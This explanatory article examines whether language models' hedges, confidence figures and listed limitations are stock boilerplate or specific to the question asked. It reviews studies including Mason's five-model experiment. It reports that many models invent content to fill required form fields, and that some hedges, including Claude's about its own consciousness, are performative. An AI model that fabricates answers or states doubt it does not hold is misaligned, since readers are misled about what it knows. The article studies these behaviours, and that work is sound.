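# Testing whether language models' declared uncertainty is boilerplate or specific to what they were asked

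## What does it mean for a language model to declare uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which, then produces text one small piece at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers often include a statement of doubt, such as a percentage, a "probably", or a note that the information may be out of date. A user can also ask for such a statement, and the model will nearly always supply one. The model can meet this request with a statement shaped by the question or with one it would have attached to any question, and a reader who sees only one answer usually cannot tell which it is.

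Researchers have devised several tests to distinguish boilerplate uncertainty from specific uncertainty. Mason (2026) uses many of them in *From Scalars to Tensors*, a study that required five models to list what they could not evaluate about five short statements. One statement was "The number of stars in the universe is even", which makes a good running example because nobody knows whether it is true and it is easy to say why. A statement or question that a researcher puts to a model is usually called a stimulus.

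### Sampling and instruction-following

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, which divides every score before the conversion, controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the rest have negligible probabilities. At temperature 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. At temperature 0.7 its probability is about 81%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

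Small differences early in a text change everything that follows. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a software tool for comparing models' outputs, three runs of one prompt produced texts of 442, 409 and 368 words. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured the effect on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, distinct answers made up about 99% of the total. Even at temperature 0, they made up 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama, because the hardware and software that serve a model add some variation.

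A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers send it several times to learn what the model tends to declare. They call each answer a repetition. Mason took five repetitions per statement from each model, at temperature 0.7. A caveat that appears in only one of the five may be due more to random sampling than to the statement.

Developers also train the raw text predictor further until it reliably does what a prompt asks, including filling in forms. Software often asks for a model's answer as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and models tend to fill in a required field even when they lack the information for it. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social-media posts with engagement counts (such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. In free prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of forty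 trials. When the answer had to be JSON with a required field for the mood of the replies, it invented one in all forty. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in every trial under that condition.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form in all forty trials and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company, fabricated in 90% of trials. Usman concludes that resistance to fabricating depends on training, not size.

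Mason's prompt had a required list of this kind, and it added, "You MUST declare at least one loss." Such a prompt should produce a filled list whatever the stimulus. The kind of field also matters, because a model can fill a required free-text field by writing that there is nothing to report. Usman also gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, with a required free-text field for a quotation from the customer. In twenty trials, the model never invented a quotation and instead wrote that no quote was available.

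### A number, a phrase or a list

Declared uncertainty comes in three forms. The most compact is a number. Mason asked for a rating from 0 to 1 of a statement's indeterminacy (I), meaning how far its truth value is unknown or undetermined. Other researchers ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Numbers are easy to average and compare, but a stated number is not a direct measure of the model's internal probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four signals on multiple-choice questions: the model's internal probabilities for the options, how often it chose each option over many samples, its hedging phrases, and its stated confidence figure. They tested calibration, meaning whether answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The internal probabilities were the best calibrated and the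 stated figures the worst.

Hedging phrases such as "I think", "it might be" or "if my information is up to date" are a more natural way to declare uncertainty than numbers. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) prefers such language and tells models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. But readers interpret the same phrase differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a given phrase conveyed. For English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, and some readers gave ranges for the same phrase that did not overlap. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to hedge in words gave better confidence estimates than stated numbers did on NQ-Open, a set of factual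 questions. However, the study had to score the phrases by averaging its annotators' ratings, and the paper acknowledges that an average represents such varied interpretations poorly.

The remaining form is a listed limitation, a separate item that names an obstacle to answering. Mason calls this a declared loss. In each one, the model states what it cannot evaluate, why this limits the assessment, and how severe the effect is on a scale from 0 to 1. For the stars statement, Mistral Medium 3.1 gave a severity of 1.0 to the impossibility of finding the exact count by observation, 0.9 to "Definition of 'universe' in cosmological context", and 0.8 to the problem of what "even" would mean if the quantity were infinite.

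Numbers and hedges show how much doubt there is, while a list of reasons also shows what the doubt is about. For example, an indeterminacy of 1.0 suits both the stars statement and "This sentence is false", but for entirely different reasons. A list states the reasons, so a reader can check whether they fit. However, a list can also seem thoughtful more easily than a bare 1.0 can.

### Four readings of a listed limitation

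A limitation that a model writes in response to the stars statement could be any of at least four things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reading | Example | With another stimulus | From another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boilerplate | "As an AI, I can make mistakes, so check important facts." | Same sentence | Just as true |
| Slot-filled template | "I cannot verify the number of stars in the universe." | Same sentence, new topic | Just as true |
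| Apt comment on the statement | "Nobody can count the stars exactly, and one star more or less turns even into odd." | Different reason | Just as true |
| Report of the model's own limits | "I recall only rough estimates of the number of stars, and I give a different one each time." | Depends on what the model knows | Possibly false |

Boilerplate is the clearest example of templated compliance, which means declaring uncertainty out of habit or because the format calls for it, in words that don't depend on what the model was asked. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that changing the chat template, the fixed markup that software wraps around a conversation, changed how often stock disclaimers about being an AI appeared, even though the model and the question stayed the same.

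Slot-filled templates are harder to catch because they can pass for apt comments. "I cannot verify the number of stars in the universe" is true and on topic, and someone who saw only that answer might well give the model credit for it. But the pattern "I cannot verify X" accepts any X, so it fits the stars only by luck. It would just as readily produce "I cannot verify the number of bones in the human hand", although any anatomy textbook gives that number. It also misses what is peculiar about the statement on stars, which concerns whether their number is even, so that miscounting by a single star would change the answer. An apt comment picks out a detail like this, and its substance changes to fit the stimulus. This is called stimulus-specific content.

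Real declarations are harder to classify. Mistral's item about the definition of "universe" could be an apt remark, or it could come from a template like "definition of [noun] in [field] context", which would work for almost any sentence with a noun in it. The item about "even" and infinite quantities is much harder to produce by filling in a template. Examining one item can't show whether it is boilerplate, so the useful tests compare declarations across many stimuli.

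An apt comment can be mistaken for a report of the model's own limits because of its grammar. "I cannot determine whether the number of stars is even" sounds like an admission about the speaker, but an astronomer or any other model could say the same, since the obstacle lies in the universe. Mason prompts the model for "What you cannot evaluate", which makes every item read as a remark about the model, whatever its content. Self-specific content has to track what this particular model knows or can do, beyond what any informed reader could say about the stimulus. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its list of the causes of uncertainty, which separates gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning from limits inherent in the world. The uncertainty about the stars comes almost entirely from limits in the world, so a perfectly honest answer might contain no self-specific content.

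In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose a standard for a real self-report, which anyone can check by repeating the question. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it would probably give a conflicting one. The invented self-report in the table makes this kind of claim, so repeating the question twenty times would confirm or refute it. No similar test could check "nobody can count the stars exactly" as a claim about the model. Mason acknowledges that declared losses are the model's self-report, not a direct observation of its internal state.

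### Jaccard similarity

Comparing declarations across models, stimuli or repetitions takes some measure of overlap. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two sets runs from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose one model's limitations for "This sentence is false" are {self-reference, two-valued truth}, and another's are {self-reference, two-valued truth, ambiguity}. They share two of the three distinct items, so their similarity is 2/3, even though the longer list contains everything in the shorter one.

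The items in that example are themes, categories to which a researcher assigns declarations with different wording. The items can also be single words, but the measure then behaves differently. "Cannot count every star" and "exact total is unobservable" make much the same point but share no words, so their similarity is 0. "Cannot verify star count" and "cannot verify tomorrow's rain" come from one template and share two of six distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. The measure correctly detects the shared wording in the second pair but misses the shared point in the first, so low word overlap is weak evidence of different content. Nicholson found that answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.7 had an average word-level similarity of only 0.52 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for Llama.

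Grouping statements by theme avoids the paraphrase problem but requires a judgement about where each category ends. A broad theme such as "lack of empirical access" would include both the invented template about verifying the number of stars and the invented comment about counting them exactly, which would hide the difference between them.

### Why it matters to someone who relies on the caveats

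Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong. If it attaches a caveat to all 100, a reader who sees the caveat should still put the chance of error at 20%. Suppose it instead attaches the caveat to 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. Then 18 of the 42 answers with a caveat are wrong (43%), compared with 2 of the 58 without one (about 3%), so the reader can use the caveats to decide which answers to check. A caveat that is equally common on right and wrong answers, even a rare one, gives no information about whether a particular answer is wrong.

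Numerical confidence can also be uninformative about individual answers, even when it is well calibrated. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that states a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. When confidence separates them only partly, withholding the least confident answers also discards correct ones. In a simulation they built to match published calibration results, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% this way discarded 52% of the correct answers.

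A caveat can be good advice even when a model gives it to almost everyone. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models mental-health cases ranging from first-episode schizophrenia to ordinary stress. When people were writing about themselves or a relative, 95% of the answers recommended consulting a professional. Perhaps most of those people should, but the recommendation cannot help them judge whether a case is urgent. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, also raises the possibility that some users stop noticing similar warnings when they see them repeatedly, while others take the warnings as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

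A slot-filled template probably misleads readers more than plain boilerplate does. Readers soon learn to skip "I can make mistakes". But when a model is asked about the stars and its caveat mentions them, the caveat looks as though it came from examining the question. That invites readers to trust it, even though the model only filled in a template.

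## Do language models express uncertainty out of habit?

A model might hedge because hedging was common in its training text or because its developer rewarded it, and the question might make little difference. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 constantly calls a claim literally wrong and then concedes that a weaker version is plausible, and that this has little to do with whether the claim is true. Horn did not count how often this happened, and people notice an irritating phrase more than its absence. More systematic evidence comes from a model trained only on old Chinese books.

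### Humility formulas in Classical Chinese

This question is hard to answer by studying chatbots, because developers first train them to predict text and then train them in how to answer, and either stage could produce a hedge. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, left out the second stage. They trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The training text included histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras, medical works and poetry.

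They then asked the model about familiar things and about things its training text could not cover. When asked in classical phrasing what Bitcoin is, it described the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty. They sampled 30 to 50 answers per prompt and counted set phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". The model used these phrases at a higher rate on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the opposite of what would happen if the phrases tracked ignorance. A gap this large would turn up about 2.3% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.023).

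Chen and colleagues attribute the model's expressions of uncertainty to a convention of politeness in the old texts it was trained on. In these texts, an official often opens with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model learned the formula along with the kind of exchange in which it appears, so a familiar question triggers it. A question about Bitcoin resembles nothing in the training text, so the model makes up an answer without the formula.

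This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The list of phrases also contains plain negations and rhetorical questions like "how could one know?", and the paper gives only one combined rate, so it's unclear how much of the 8.3% comes from ministers expressing humility. Chen and colleagues call their keyword counting crude. A story in which a general does not know where the enemy is would presumably count as a hedge too.

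The p-value is also weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from comparing the two rates at seven checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a single training run. Each copy inherits most of what the previous one learned, so if the model picked up a quirk early, the quirk could appear in several checkpoints and the test would count it each time. Chen and colleagues point this out and call the effect "suggestive rather than definitive". They also did not correct the p-value for the other comparisons they ran.

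They repeated the count on seven older models that also had no training in how to answer: four sizes of the English model GPT-2 and three Japanese models called rinna. The GPT-2 models hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the Japanese models less than 1% of the time. None of the seven showed a statistically significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. So of the eight models, only the Classical Chinese one hedged significantly more on familiar questions, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar ones, as a model would if its hedges were useful. But the GPT-2 models were asked only ten familiar and twenty unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese models only five of each. The largest GPT-2 hedged more on the unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), but thirty questions are too few to tell whether that was luck.

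The Classical Chinese model did have information that could have supported better hedging. Chen and colleagues measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. It is calculated as

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 31 means that the model did about as badly as if it had been choosing among 31 equally likely tokens at every step. Its average was 31 for descriptions of real historical events and 75 for invented ones. For real events with an absurd addition, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying, it was 133. The model nevertheless continued the invented stories as fluently as the real ones. (Whether the hedges of today's chatbots match their internal confidence is a separate question, which needs different evidence.)

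Chen and colleagues conclude that conventions in the training data entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. That conclusion is too strong, because they never tested the effect of changing those conventions, for example by deleting stock phrases of humility and retraining the model. They also conclude that a model needs explicit training to say "I don't know" at the right moments, and they cite Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence in words. If such training can work, a raw text predictor's failure to express uncertainty appropriately is weak evidence about a chatbot whose developer has tried to correct that failure.

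### Performed and genuine hedges

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to separate current chatbots' empty hedges from real ones by their form. In this scheme, a genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or shows how strongly it is held, as with "probably", "might", "we measured" and "judging by the biopsy results". A performed marker sounds uncertain without naming a source of uncertainty. It can be a phrase about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers", or a reference to an unstated condition, such as "from a certain perspective".

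The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human essays predate November 2022, which rules out help from ChatGPT. The table gives the average number of markers per sentence.

| Writer | Performed markers | Genuine markers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.114 | 0.242 |
| Human experts | 0.057 | 0.283 |
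| Human non-experts | 0.058 | 0.182 |

A model would use about eleven performed hedges in a 100-sentence essay, and a person about six. The models also used more genuine markers than the non-experts did.

Most of the excess seems to come from the gestures. Bakhshi counted an average of 7.3 complexity phrases in a model's essay and 4.6 in an expert's, though the models' essays were somewhat longer. Subtracting these phrases from the total performed markers leaves four or five gestures per model essay and less than one per human essay. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but the difference is large. The models also ended 24% of their essays on an open question, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for non-experts, although the models had been instructed to take a clear position.

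A list of words and phrases can misclassify both performed and genuine hedges. Suppose a model responds to the statement that the number of stars in the universe is even by writing, "Judging by current surveys, the number is probably even." That contains two markers of genuine hedging, but it is nonsense, because no survey could favour even over odd. Now suppose it writes, "It depends on how one defines the universe." This would presumably count as a performed hedge, since Bakhshi lists "It depends on how one defines causation" as an example of one. But it makes a fair point, because the part of the universe we can observe may hold far fewer stars than the whole. The humility formulas have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues remark that on the surface they look just like a genuine admission of ignorance.

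Bakhshi used a language model rather than a fixed word list to mark each sentence according to written definitions, and the model could in principle take the context into account. The study did not formally check the model's marks against those of human coders, so we don't know how often a person would have agreed with them. The definitions also concern the form of a sentence more than its truth. "Judging by the biopsy results" counts as genuine whether or not there was a biopsy, and models do invent evidence, as Usman's experiments with required form fields showed.

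Differences in instructions also complicate the comparison between models and people. The models' prompt included the instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the people had written their essays years earlier for their own reasons. Bakhshi thinks this instruction encouraged genuine hedges and reduced performed ones, and that the real gap is therefore larger. But the instruction could equally have led the models to use more stock phrases. A second set of model essays, written without it, would have helped settle this. Magazine editors cutting filler is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the non-experts, some of whom published on the open platform Medium, used performed hedges as rarely as the experts.

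The study is decent evidence that chatbots overuse certain stock phrases, but much weaker evidence that any particular hedge is empty.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Researchers can also look for habit by searching the training data. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) worked mainly with OLMo models, whose training text is public. They had a model answer a factual question, then prompted it again for the probability that its answer was correct. For each exchange, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the figure the model gave. They did this separately for the model's initial training text and its later training data.

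They then estimated which documents had more influence. A gradient describes how small changes to a model's internal numbers would affect its errors on a given text. If a training document and an exchange have gradients that point the same way, learning from the document should also make the exchange more likely. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

influence = (g_d · g_x) / (|g_d| |g_x|)

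Here g_d is the gradient for the document and g_x is the gradient for the exchange. The researchers compared the influence of every document about the question with that of every document about confidence. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the document about the question had more influence by the number in which it had less. A ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence generally had more influence than text about the subject.

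The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three OLMo models in the main comparison, which means documents about the question won about 44% of the comparisons. For the two smaller models, the ratios were 1.42 and 1.16, so these documents won 59% and 54%. Xia and colleagues warn that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their figures support this concern for one of the three models, by a modest margin.

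It is also somewhat unclear what the ratio measures. Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation after deleting the stated confidence from the exchange, and got 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But if deleting the stated confidence hardly changes the ratio, the ratio is weak evidence of where that confidence came from. It may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request, which they left in. The researchers acknowledge other limits, including that matching by shared words misses documents that make the same point in different words, and that one document can have both kinds of influence.

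Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, includes this work and states the conclusion more broadly. Its abstract suggests that models may learn to express confidence "from linguistic patterns rather than from content-based evidence", and its closing summary calls stated confidence "often weakly grounded" in relevant evidence. Two of the three ratios are evidence against this broader conclusion.

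Another experiment in the thesis is more useful here because it tests whether confidence scores track meaning. A good score should differ more between two answers with different meanings than between two paraphrases of one answer. Xia found that stated confidence did poorly on this test, as did a method that rescales the model's internal probabilities and another that trains a separate program to predict whether an answer is right. A habit of speech can't be the whole explanation, since the last two methods don't ask the model to state its confidence.

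A model's stated confidence could still be informative even if it were traced perfectly to generic training documents. People also learn the phrase "I'm 80% sure" from hearing others use it, and some of them are right about 80% of the time when they say it. The important test is whether the figure changes with the question, and counting influential documents doesn't measure that.

### Claude's uncertainty about its own consciousness

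The question of whether a trained expression means anything also comes up in a dispute about how Claude talks about itself. The essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* (2026) compares three models' answers to a question about whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it honestly didn't know, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote that they did not think they were. All three are large language models, and nobody has shown that they differ in consciousness, so their answers presumably differ because their developers trained them differently.

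The essay quotes Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, as saying that the company aims for Claude to respond with uncertainty that reflects the company's own. Fish added that Anthropic would also want any independent perspective Claude has to come through, but that training overwhelmingly shapes these answers.

The essay describes two ways such training could work. Developers could reward uncertain answers and penalise confident ones, and the model would then express uncertainty whatever else it had learned. Or they could give the model their reasons for being uncertain and let it reach another conclusion without penalty. If the model still ended up uncertain, its uncertainty would be connected to its other beliefs and would not be a mere performance, even though it came from training. As an example of what the first method could lead to, the essay cites Chinese models that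 deny censored facts and, it says, don't believe their own denials. It offers no comparable evidence that Claude believes one thing about its consciousness and says another.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's testing and behaviour, Anthropic describes tracing the source of the hedges with influence functions, the same general kind of method that Xia and colleagues used. The hedges often traced back to data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic found this unsurprising because the constitution it uses to train Claude raises the same uncertainties. The company called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative".

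The essay quotes this apparent admission at length but omits two points on the other side. Anthropic also wrote that hedging seemed appropriate here, since the model probably can't observe its own internal states reliably. And it found that the hedges varied and drew on varied training data, including explanations of what models can do, which suggested that they were "not solely retrieval of a memorized script". The system card gives no figures for any of this, so outsiders can't judge how much was script. In the card, Anthropic also says it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions. The essay takes this to imply that Anthropic had done so, which is a reasonable guess, but the card doesn't state it.

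Anthropic had another Claude model interview a later model, Claude Mythos 5, about its circumstances, with about 40 interviews on each of 41 starting questions. In 99% of its responses, Mythos 5 said that it could not verify whether its introspection had any access to its underlying computation. In 82%, it said that its opinion of its own situation might be a product of training. *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary on Anthropic's tests of another model, reports similar rates of 97% and 74%.

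The interview questions were all about the model itself, and doubts about introspection bear on most of them, so a model could express those doubts 99% of the time without reciting boilerplate. A better test would include questions about the model that don't depend on introspection, such as how much text it can process at once, and check whether the hedge disappears. The hedge isn't particular to Mythos 5. Doubts about introspection appeared in 83% to 99% of responses across all six models that Anthropic compared, and they probably apply equally to each.

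The worry that training had shaped the model's self-reports appeared in about 20% of summarised opinions from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in about 80% from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic does not believe that any change in its training justified more concern, or that the newer models had become more self-aware. It suggests that the training data may have contained more discussion of the risk. If so, the newer models raised the worry four times as often because people were writing more about it. The worry could still be correct, but its frequency would be better evidence of what was in the training data than of anything about the model.

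The reply is that an attitude's origin matters less than its present effects. Anthropic takes this view of Claude's values and preferences, which also come from training. It considers a value meaningful to the extent that Claude understands and endorses it, which might show in whether the value guides Claude's behaviour in many situations and survives challenge. Anthropic admits that it does not yet measure this thoroughly. The same standard seems fair for uncertainty. If Claude's doubt about its consciousness is more than a stock phrase, it should be consistent with Claude's other answers and hold up under questioning, unless someone gives Claude a good reason to change its mind.

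The evidence is mixed. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, conducted 259 interviews with two early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published Eleos's summary. When asked whether it was conscious, the model expressed uncertainty, but when interviewers pressed for a more definite answer, it usually gave a qualified yes. The model may have expressed uncertainty out of habit while holding a different view. It may also have given in to pressure, although Eleos found it much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on these topics. Or it may have accurately reported a view that leans slightly towards yes, in which case "I'm uncertain" and "if I had to choose, yes" are both honest answers.

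## What happened when five models were required to list what they could not evaluate?

Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5 were all about the model itself, so they can't show whether a model's doubts change with the subject. In April 2026, Mason published a comparison of the limitations that five models listed for five unrelated statements. The study began as an attempt to fix a method of rating uncertainty, and the question of whether the lists were boilerplate arose during that work.

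### Separate ratings for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked language models to rate statements using neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache introduced in 1998. It gives each statement three scores from 0 to 1, for truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). Unlike the probabilities that a statement is true, undecided or false, these scores don't have to add up to 1. A moral dilemma can therefore score 0.6 for truth, 0.5 for indeterminacy and 0.5 for falsity.

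In a first version of the study, from December 2025, the pair had four OpenAI models respond once to each of five statements. In 7 of the 20 answers, the scores added up to more than 1. The pair call this "hyper-truth" and argue that it lets a model express conflicts that probabilities would hide.

To find out whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI, Mason tested one model each from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3), Alibaba (Qwen3-235B) and Mistral (Medium 3.1). The pair had not published their prompts, so Mason wrote new ones from their descriptions. Mason kept the same five statements, each of which represents a different kind of uncertainty.

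| Kind of uncertainty | Statement |
|---|---|
| Paradox | "This sentence is false." |
| Ignorance | "The number of stars in the universe is even." |
| Vagueness | "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall." |
| Moral conflict | Lying to save an innocent person's life is "morally right and wrong at the same time" |
| Future event | "It will rain in New York tomorrow." |

Each model rated each statement five times at temperature 0.7. Of the 124 usable answers, 104 (84%) had scores that added up to more than 1.

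That percentage is less impressive than it looks. Picture every possible set of three scores as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The sets that add up to 1 or less fill a pyramid in one corner, which takes up 1/6 of the cube. So if a program chose its three scores completely at random, the chance of hyper-truth would be

P(T + I + F > 1) = 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, or about 83%

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache put this chance at one half. They compare it with the 66% they found in a larger second round and conclude that models systematically prefer such ratings. But the correct chance is higher than 66%. The models plainly don't choose at random, so neither rate proves much, but a high rate of hyper-truth is not in itself evidence that a model has noticed a conflict.

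### The same ratings for a paradox and an unknowable fact

The ratings of individual statements are more informative. For "This sentence is false", Claude rated truth, indeterminacy and falsity as (0.5, 1, 0.5) all five times. DeepSeek gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all five times. Llama always gave (0, 1, 0), and Mistral gave the same in four of its five answers. Qwen switched between Claude's answer and Llama's.

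All of these are defensible, since philosophers don't agree about the sentence either. But Mistral also usually rated the statement about the stars (0, 1, 0), and GPT-4o had given both statements that rating in the original experiment. Mason calls this the Absorption problem, because indeterminacy absorbs the other two scores.

An indeterminacy of 1 suits both the claim that the number of stars is even and the paradox, but for different reasons. More information could settle the claim about stars, assuming their number is finite, but not the paradox, which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Mason therefore blames the format rather than the models, and asked whether a list of reasons would distinguish the two statements.

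### The demand for at least one loss

The new prompt kept the three ratings and added a field called "losses". It described the model as an expert in neutrosophic logic and "epistemic honesty". It required the model to state what it could not evaluate, what limited its assessment, and why it gave its indeterminacy score. Each declared loss had three fields, named "what", "why" and "severity".

The prompt required at least one loss and included the sentence "Honesty about limits is required." It also allowed no text outside the JSON object, so the output could not include a separate sentence stating that there was nothing to declare.

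All five models answered this prompt five times for each statement, which makes 125 answers. (Mistral's lists were so long that many broke off at the length limit, and Mason ran that model again with a higher one.) The main comparison is between the paradox and the stars, the pair that the ratings had confused. It uses two measures. One is the distance between the ratings, found by adding up the differences in the three scores:

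distance = |T₁ − T₂| + |I₁ − I₂| + |F₁ − F₂|

One measure is the distance between the two statements' ratings, which runs from 0 for identical ratings to 3. For example, (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) are 1 apart. The other is the Jaccard similarity between the words in the two statements' "what" fields.

| Model | Distance between ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.000 | 0.066 |
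| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.340 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.540 | 0.083 |

Three of the models gave the two statements almost the same ratings, but all five described their limitations in almost entirely different words for each statement. Mistral is the clearest case. It rated both statements (0, 1, 0), but its lists are easy to match to the statements. For the paradox, it listed "Self-referential paradox resolution", "Formal system dependency" and "Contextual grounding of 'this sentence'". For the stars, it listed "Empirical unknowability of the exact number of stars" and items about the definition of "universe" and the meaning of "even".

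Mason also compared Mistral's vocabulary across all ten pairs of statements. The similarities ranged from 0.061, for the paradox and the stars, to 0.143, for John's height and the lie. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.066 elsewhere, a negligible difference.) The three pairs with the least overlap were those among the paradox, the stars and the rain, the statements that Mistral's ratings did least to tell apart because they were almost identical.

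The five models produced 417 declarations with 324 distinct descriptions, and no description appeared under more than one statement. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of boilerplate. If the models had been attaching a sentence like "As an AI, I can make mistakes" to everything, it would have appeared under every statement.

Different words show only that the output depends on the statement. A program that copied the subject of each sentence into a blank would also produce different words for different statements. The differences therefore don't establish Mason's stronger conclusion, that the model "has" the distinction internally and the ratings can't express it.

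### Why a slot-filled template would also pass

Suppose that a model's list for one statement contains k words from a fixed pattern and m words about the topic. Its list for another statement has the same k fixed words and m different topic words. The two lists share k words, and there are k + 2m distinct words in total, so

J = k / (k + 2m)

If two lists share 8 fixed words and each has 40 topic words of its own, their similarity is 8/88, or about 0.09. That is within the range that Mason found, even though every item in such lists could have come from a template. Forty topic words is not many for a model that writes about five items in each of five answers.

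The formula also limits how much of the wording could have been fixed. If the two lists are equally long, the share of each list that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J). This share is about 18% for Claude, which had the highest overlap, and about 11% for Llama, which had the lowest. More than four fifths of each vocabulary therefore changed with the statement.

This does rule out wordy templates. If a model always wrote "I cannot verify whether [statement]. The meaning of [word] is unclear.", its responses for the paradox and for the stars would share 9 of 17 distinct words. That is a similarity of 0.53, and no model came close to it.

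However, the prompt asked for a brief description in the "what" field, and Mistral's items are short noun phrases with little room for fixed wording. A repeated pattern would be easier to spot in the "why" fields, where the models explained their answers, but the comparison didn't include those fields.

The low similarities also need a baseline. Mason's table compares each statement with itself, but the result is exactly 1 because the two vocabularies are identical. A better baseline would compare lists from separate repetitions of the same statement. A drop to 0.06 for another statement would be striking if two of Mistral's lists about the stars typically had a similarity of 0.5, but if they typically had 0.12, much of the difference would be ordinary rewording. Nicholson's figures of about 0.5 for repeated prompts suggest that the drop is real, but those came from whole answers by other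 models, and short lists may vary more. Anyone could calculate the better baseline from Mason's published data.

The main problem, which a better word count wouldn't solve, is that the topic and the kind of uncertainty always change together. One statement is about stars and the other is about a self-referential sentence, so any difference between the lists could come from either the topic or the kind of uncertainty. Two more statements would help separate them. "The number of grains of sand on Earth is even" changes the topic but keeps the same kind of uncertainty as the original statement about stars. "The universe contains many stars" keeps the topic but is hard to evaluate because "many" is vague. If the lists are specific to the statements, they should give much the same reasons for the sand statement and the original star statement, and different reasons for the two star statements.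 If they are boilerplate, they should give the same reasons for all three, with only the nouns changed.

Mason acknowledges that word overlap is a crude measure and that a better one might find similar ideas behind the different words. Mason also accepts that five statements are a small set.

### The objection that this is "just instruction-following"

The models may have supplied ratings and losses only because the prompt asked for them, in which case the apparent structure means nothing. Mason calls this the "just instruction-following" objection. It explains why every answer contained a list, but not why Mistral's list for the paradox was about self-reference, unless following the instruction includes working out what would be suitable to write. Every declared loss may be produced this way, but it would still be useful to a reader if it were accurate.

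Mason uses four tests to answer the objection:

- A severity test checks whether the severity of the declared losses rises and falls with the indeterminacy score.
- A convergence test checks whether different models name the same themes for the same statement.
- A tautology test uses statements that can't be false, such as "2+2=4", and checks whether the models still declare serious limitations.
- An ablation test, which removes parts of the prompt, checks whether the same themes appear when nothing requires the model to declare a loss.

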